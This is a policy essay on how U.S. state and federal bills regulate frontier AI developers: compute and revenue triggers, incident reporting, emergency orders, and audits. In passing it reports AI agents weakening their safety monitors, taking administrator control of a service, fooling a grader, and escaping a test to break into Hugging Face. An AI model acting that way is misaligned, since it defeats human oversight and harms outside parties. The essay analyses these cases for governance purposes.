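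The duties would cover the company's conduct as a whole, because a law that only required tests of each model would not cover some dangers. For example, a foreign government could steal a secret algorithm and use it to build its own powerful model, or executives could quietly abolish the committee that could have stopped a dangerous launch.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks and contrast them with drug makers. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the company does after it leaves the factory, so regulators mostly approve drugs one at a time. A safe financial product can suddenly become risky if its bank fails, so regulators supervise the bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a widely used AI system is more like the financial product, because attackers keep finding ways around its safeguards and its developer has to keep watching it.

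The contrast between drug regulation and bank supervision is less sharp than suggested, since drug regulators also inspect factories. Bank supervisors can measure whether a bank has enough capital to absorb its losses. Nobody has an equivalent measure of whether a developer can control its AI agents, so an AI inspector would have to rely more on judgment.

Supervising the company avoids the question of when a changed model becomes a new one. Developers constantly adjust their models and combine them with other software. If a law requires a safety report for each new model, lawyers will argue over which changes count. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in any of its systems, and report major decisions in between.

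People who agree on which companies a law should cover could still disagree about how strict the duties should be. The law could require only disclosure, or it could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or constant government inspection like that of nuclear plants.

### The state laws

California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act place their heaviest duties on companies that have large revenues and have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan had called it a sensible intermediate step to combine a partly model-based trigger with company-wide duties.

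| | California: Senate Bill 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for the main duties | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and over $500 million in revenue the year before | The same |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Similar, plus registering with a new state office |
| Loss of control | The framework must address models that get around oversight; a loss of control is reportable if it causes death or injury | Closely follows California's approach |
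| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

In California, a smaller company that trains such a model must still publish a report when it releases the model and must report serious incidents. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 is a third law of this type. In its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill, Rep. Trahan's office groups it with the other two as closely related laws on frontier safety.

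A similar bill, House Bill 286, failed in Utah. It combined the same 10^26 threshold with a $500 million revenue test, and passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state's Senate majority leader, calling it "an unfixable bill", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### The FRONTIER Act

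The main federal bill of this kind is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Some accounts date it to June, when the two released a broader draft called the Great American AI Act.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, has three tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". It must publish a report with each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

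A frontier developer counts as "large" if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development and taken in more than $50 million in revenue over the past 36 months. It must publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay an independent auditor to check each year that it has done so. Every three months, it must send the government a summary of catastrophic risks from models it uses internally.

A developer counts as "very large" if it has spent at least $10 billion and taken in more than $5 billion over the same period. Such a developer must also hire a government-licensed verification organisation to judge whether its precautions are good enough. That organisation could see unredacted records and would report at least every six months.

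The bill treats loss of control more strictly than California's law does, because a developer would have to report it even if nobody was hurt. But the bill doesn't define the term. If an agent ignores its instructions for an hour before staff switch it off, one developer might report a loss of control while another might call it a software fault.

Officials could raise the thresholds for training compute, spending and revenue but not lower them. This should reassure people who fear that a regulator will later extend the law to small developers, though it is a poor fit for a technology that keeps getting cheaper.

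### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." This power applies to developers in all three tiers and includes models they use only internally. To use it, the Secretary must find a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

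A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The Secretary would normally have to warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if the danger was too imminent. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

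The bill would also give companies some protection. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. In June 2026, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models offline for 18 days, without a clear public standard. Under the bill, officials would have to explain the danger and state what the company must do to get the order lifted. They might still avoid the procedure by citing a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign buyers.

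Developers are least protected while an order is provisional. A developer could ask the Commerce Department for a hearing, but a court could review the order before a final one followed only if the developer raised a constitutional claim. Forty-five days is a long time for a company that releases a new model every few months. But if the danger is real, a judge who suspended the order by mistake could do far more harm than the delay would.

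### The November rewrite

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general laws such as consumer protection law.

This would have freed some companies from duties they already have. One example is a company with $600 million in yearly revenue that has spent $300 million on AI over three years and trained a model above the compute threshold. California requires such a company to publish a safety framework. The federal bill would not have required one, because the company has spent less than $1 billion, and California could no longer have enforced its own requirement.

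Trahan changed her approach after the midterm elections. Her 19 November outline would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Courts or officials would then have to decide which law was stricter. Reporting deadlines are simple to compare, but the decision is harder if a state requires more audits and the federal law requires better ones.

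Lau and colleagues report that the new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. I. J. Good described this process in 1965. A duty on the company suits it well because most of the work happens before there is a product. Trahan had not published the text of the new bill by late November.

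### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require a company to be able to cut off individual users as well as shut its system down. A company that defied the Homeland Security secretary's order to slow or shut down a system could pay up to $20 million a day.

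The bill covers a system only if it would cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and if the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read strictly, this would exempt a model in its first year on the market, because it would have had no revenue the year before. The bill requires the secretary to update the definitions every year, and the secretary could correct this then.

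The bill defines loss of control broadly, as any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, whether or not people can stop it. Removing a safety monitor without permission would count, so the bill could have applied to the OpenAI agents that weakened their monitors during ordinary coding work in October.

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Rep. Lieu's office presented the bill as an answer to the break-in at Hugging Face. But the bill excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the break-in began in a hacking test with a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A lawyer could argue that the test ended once the agents left their controlled environment. Even then, the bill would not cover the research model,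 because it had no customers.

### Spending or revenue

The choice between spending and revenue matters most for a company that builds powerful AI before it sells anything. For example, a laboratory that opened last year might have spent $2 billion on frontier AI and earned $50 million. It might also have trained one model with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of over $100 million.

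| Rule | Financial test | Does the laboratory meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law | More than $1 billion in AI research spending in a year | Yes |
| California and New York, main duties | More than $500 million in annual revenue | No |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | At least $1 billion in spending and more than $50 million in revenue over 36 months | No, by one dollar |
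| AI Kill Switch Act | At least $500 million in revenue from the system in the previous year | No |

The laboratory's status under the FRONTIER Act would change as soon as it made another sale, because the bill requires the totals to be recalculated every month. The state laws and the AI Kill Switch Act would not cover the laboratory until its revenue had grown tenfold.

Revenue is a reasonable test if the aim is to protect customers, since it roughly indicates how many people depend on a product. It also shows that a company can afford to comply. Loss of control can happen inside a laboratory with no customers, so spending is the better test for that danger. A law could apply to any developer that meets either test, which would cover both the laboratory and a large company that had found a cheap way to build a powerful model.

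### Developers that escape the rule

A high threshold is meant to exempt small developers, but some of them may build dangerous systems as the cost of reproducing an ability falls. If one of them publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, a later order against the company will not remove the copies already downloaded.

The FRONTIER Act could also be hard to enforce against foreign developers. It covers companies in "interstate or foreign commerce", which could include a Chinese company with American customers. But American officials would struggle to audit the company's offices or collect a fine if it had no staff or assets in the United States.

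Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, and that they have no very good answer to this problem. They suggest a separate rule if only a manageable number of smaller companies can build such systems. If more companies than that could build them, governments might have to restrict who can possess or use powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might fail without cooperation between countries. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident in strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

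The newest abilities will probably appear first at the largest developers, which is a good reason for the law to include a developer-based rule. But such a rule would offer little except an early warning to someone who mainly fears a cheap, downloadable model.

### Companies that split themselves up

A company could try to stay under a spending threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example when they decide who controls a bank. They add that an attempt to cheat would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

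When counting a company's revenue, the AI Kill Switch Act includes revenue from any company that controls it or that it controls. The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate is more awkward because it refers to control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it might leave out a subsidiary that the parent company owns directly. Congress could fix this by deleting a few words.

A partnership would be harder to catch than a subsidiary. A cloud company that does not control a laboratory might lend it $2 billion worth of chips in return for early access to its models. The laboratory could then report little spending of its own. Lawmakers could address this by counting the market value of the computing power a developer uses, as the AI Kill Switch Act does in its definition of covered systems.

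### Plans that promise little

California makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, but each company decides most of what it promises. A vague plan may therefore be easier to comply with than a demanding one. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's precautions to be adequate. It also claims that in the past two years each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own safety commitments or worked around them.

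The FRONTIER Act partly answers this objection. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and outside assessors would judge whether the largest developers' precautions were good enough. A precaution would pass if it made the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Since experts cannot agree on the probability of catastrophe, two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

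If the assessor found a weakness, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do. The bill punishes a company for failing to respond, but sets no specific penalty for an inadequate response. It leaves the Commerce Department to decide when corrective action should be compulsory. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, calls the FRONTIER Act "a visibility bill at heart", though one with a "big stick" in its emergency orders. There is a wide gap between the visibility rules and the emergency orders, because a company could have poor precautions without posing the imminent risk of killing 50 people that an order requires.

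Fines may not close that gap. California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.005% of yearly revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. The FRONTIER Act would count each day as a separate violation. A company that refused to publish its framework for a year could then owe $365 million, which would be hard to treat as a routine expense.

Even a weak plan is somewhat useful if the public can read it. Employees can compare it with what they see at work, and a court can ask why the company broke its own rule. Insurers and customers can compare one developer's promises with another's. These effects depend on people outside the company learning what it did, so audits and protection for whistleblowers matter more than the plan's length.

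### Companies that help write their own rules

A regulator that supervises fewer than ten companies will meet the same executives often. It will depend on them for technical knowledge and may hire their former staff. Its officials may come to see a reasonable rule as one that these companies already follow.

The companies were early to propose their own rules. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a blueprint for a federal framework that OpenAI published on 2 June 2026. One of its proposals was "reverse federalism", which would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones. According to ARI, all three leading developers have published blueprints of this kind. Their proposals may be good, but a company has little reason to suggest a duty that would be expensive only for itself.

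ARI accepts that developers' expertise should inform the rules, but argues that "those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them". It wants the government to have the final say on standards and to do the first inspections itself, because no independent inspection industry exists yet.

The FRONTIER Act would rely on private assessors sooner. They would need to prove their independence to get a licence, and a congressional watchdog would report on them each year. But each developer would choose its own assessor, and very few developers would be in the top tier. An assessor with four clients could lose a quarter of its income by upsetting one. The bill would also protect assessors from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, which would remove a reason to be careful. The government could make assessors less dependent on developers by assigning them to companies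 and paying them from a common fee.

### The company behind the July break-in

California's law had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI almost certainly counted as a large developer, so it had to publish a safety framework and address the danger of models getting around oversight during internal use. The break-in is evidence that a duty to write and follow a plan is not enough by itself, though one case cannot show how many incidents such plans have prevented.

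A stronger rule for developers could have helped most in May and June. It could have required the staff who noticed the agents' messages, and those who handled the alarm of 27 June, to tell a chief risk officer with the power to halt the tests. The FRONTIER Act would have given an outside assessor access to the same records. The assessor might have noticed the pattern, but its regular reports could be six months apart, so it would have needed to be looking at the logs or to hear about them from someone.

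A 72-hour reporting deadline would have changed little after the break-in, because OpenAI recognised its role on 20 July and disclosed it publicly the next day. The deadline would have mattered more for an earlier event. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. If that counted as a loss of control, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 7 July, the day it restarted the tests and four days before the agents attacked. The Commerce Department could then have ordered an extra assessment, though OpenAI could have restarted the tests without waiting for the result.

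California's law would probably not have required either event to be reported as a loss of control, because nobody was injured. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring, but only if the way they do it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could have argued that the agents were trying to fool an automated grader.

The government would have found it difficult to justify an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act. Officials would have needed to show that agents able to break into one company presented an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. They might have been able to show this if the agents had reached a hospital network or a bank. Given what happened in July, OpenAI would have had a good case against the order.

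Whether these incident duties apply also depends on the model. If OpenAI's research model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, neither California's law nor the FRONTIER Act would have required a report about it, even though OpenAI is one of the largest developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's version would avoid this gap by applying the duty to every model the company trains, stores or uses.
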